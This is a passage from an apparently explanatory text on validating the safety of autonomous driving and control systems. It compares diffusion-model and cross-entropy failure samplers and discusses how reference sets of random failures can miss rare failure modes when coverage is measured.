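In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used the same two metrics on a harder version of the intersection problem. The cars' starting positions, speeds and routes vary, and the other car can come from any of four directions. The Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula, sets the tested car's acceleration, so this controller is not learned either.

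Wang and colleagues spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting reference failures for each direction. They then trained a diffusion model for each direction and compared each one with the cross-entropy method. The last two columns give the failure rate, density and coverage.

| Other car comes from | Simulations | Reference failures | Diffusion model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
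| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 21.3%, 0.90, 0.80 | 0%, –, – |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.5%, 0.96, 0.90 | 1.3%, 0.67, 0.48 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.9%, 0.87, 0.43 | 0.7%, 0.77, 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1.6%, 0.89, 0.78 | 1.4%, 0.64, 0.38 |

The diffusion model has the higher coverage in all four cases, but it covers less than half of the failures from the west. From the north, the cross-entropy method's samples fail more than twice as often as the diffusion model's but cover about half as much. Wang and colleagues do not give k, so the scores can't be compared with those from the earlier study.

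The reference failures that a search misses are not always important. Wang and colleagues found that the diffusion model's misses from the south included trajectories with unusual sideways movement, caused by abnormal steering after the collision. The reference set therefore includes odd simulator behaviour, and a search that doesn't reproduce it loses coverage. Cutting each trajectory at the moment of impact would probably remove most of these cases.

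A follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), compressed each model to need one denoising step instead of 1,000. This cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds, fast enough for a car to use while planning its route. The failure rate rose and coverage fell for all four directions. The change was largest from the north, where the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2.3% and coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

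Wang and colleagues describe the compressed models for the other three directions as close to the originals. That seems generous for the east, where coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.58. An engineer choosing between the two versions by failure rate would pick the compressed one.

### Learned agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car and to control a simulated humanoid. They found that random testing could miss an agent's failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computation as training had.

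They trained a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then used it to choose which conditions to test. Because a good agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, they also trained the network on failures of weaker agents, such as earlier versions of the same agent. The network found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing did. By correcting for how it chose conditions, they could still estimate the agent's natural failure probability without bias. But neither the speed nor the failure probability measures recall, the share of all failing conditions that the network found.

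The reference-set method does not require a hand-written controller. In a 2023 study, Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to balance a pendulum. It failed in about 0.3% of random runs, and 10,000 runs took two minutes. At that speed, collecting 1,000 reference failures would take about 330,000 runs and a little over an hour. The study also tested a lunar lander steered by a neural network. The lander failed in about 3 of every 100,000 random runs, so a reference set of the same size would need roughly 33 million runs.

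### Modes missing from the reference

A random reference set can miss an entire failure mode. If the mode accounts for a share q of the total failure probability, a set of 1,000 references misses it with probability (1 − q)^1000, by the same formula as for random search.

| Share of failure probability | Expected references | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
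| 0.03% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

A failure mode missing from the reference set has no effect on any falsifier's score. To have a 95% chance of including a mode with 0.1% of the failure probability, the set needs about 3,000 failures. Collecting that many for the hand-written lunar lander would take 5.3 billion simulations and about 1,400 days of sampling time.

Even if a mode appears among the references, missing it may not lower coverage. Suppose only three references belong to a small mode far from all the others. Each has two neighbours in its own mode, so its third, fourth and fifth nearest neighbours are in another mode. The ball around each reference extends to its fifth nearest neighbour, so a generated failure from the other mode can fall inside it. If a method reproduces the rest of the failures perfectly but misses the small mode, each of these three references still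 counts as covered with a probability of about 1 − (1/2)³, or 88%.

A mode therefore needs at least six references before the metric can reliably show that a search missed it. To have a 95% chance of supplying six of 1,000 references, it must hold slightly more than 1% of the failure probability. Limiting the size of the balls or reporting results for each mode separately would prevent this error.

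In the driving study, a single reference set could easily have missed every failure from one direction. If the other car were equally likely to come from each direction, failures from the south would make up about 0.17% of the total. A set of 1,000 failures would contain one or two of them on average and none 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoided this by collecting references for each direction separately. A similar problem arose in training, when a single model for all four directions missed the rarer failures because most of its training data came from the north.

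A mode with 0.1% of the failure probability may hardly matter if the probabilities are right, but they depend on the noise model. Wang and colleagues set the noise level to produce a reasonable failure rate, not to match a particular sensor. A mode that is rare under this model could be common on a real road if, for example, a sensor's errors persist from one step to the next.

The trained pendulum controller may have such a mode. In the 2023 study, failing sequences that tip the pendulum one way had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −28.1 for the other way, so a typical sequence in the second group is about 44,000 times less likely. The second group's share of all failures is unknown because it also depends on how many such sequences there are. It could easily be too small to appear among 1,000 random failures. Delecki and colleagues found many failures in both directions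 with a gradient-based sampler started from several different sequences.

Failures found by other searches can fill gaps in a random reference set. Simulation can confirm that each failure is real, but its mode's share of the total failure probability is usually unknown. An evaluator should therefore report these modes separately instead of adding them to the coverage score. Collecting references separately for each direction or weather condition also helps, but only with differences the evaluator knew to look for.
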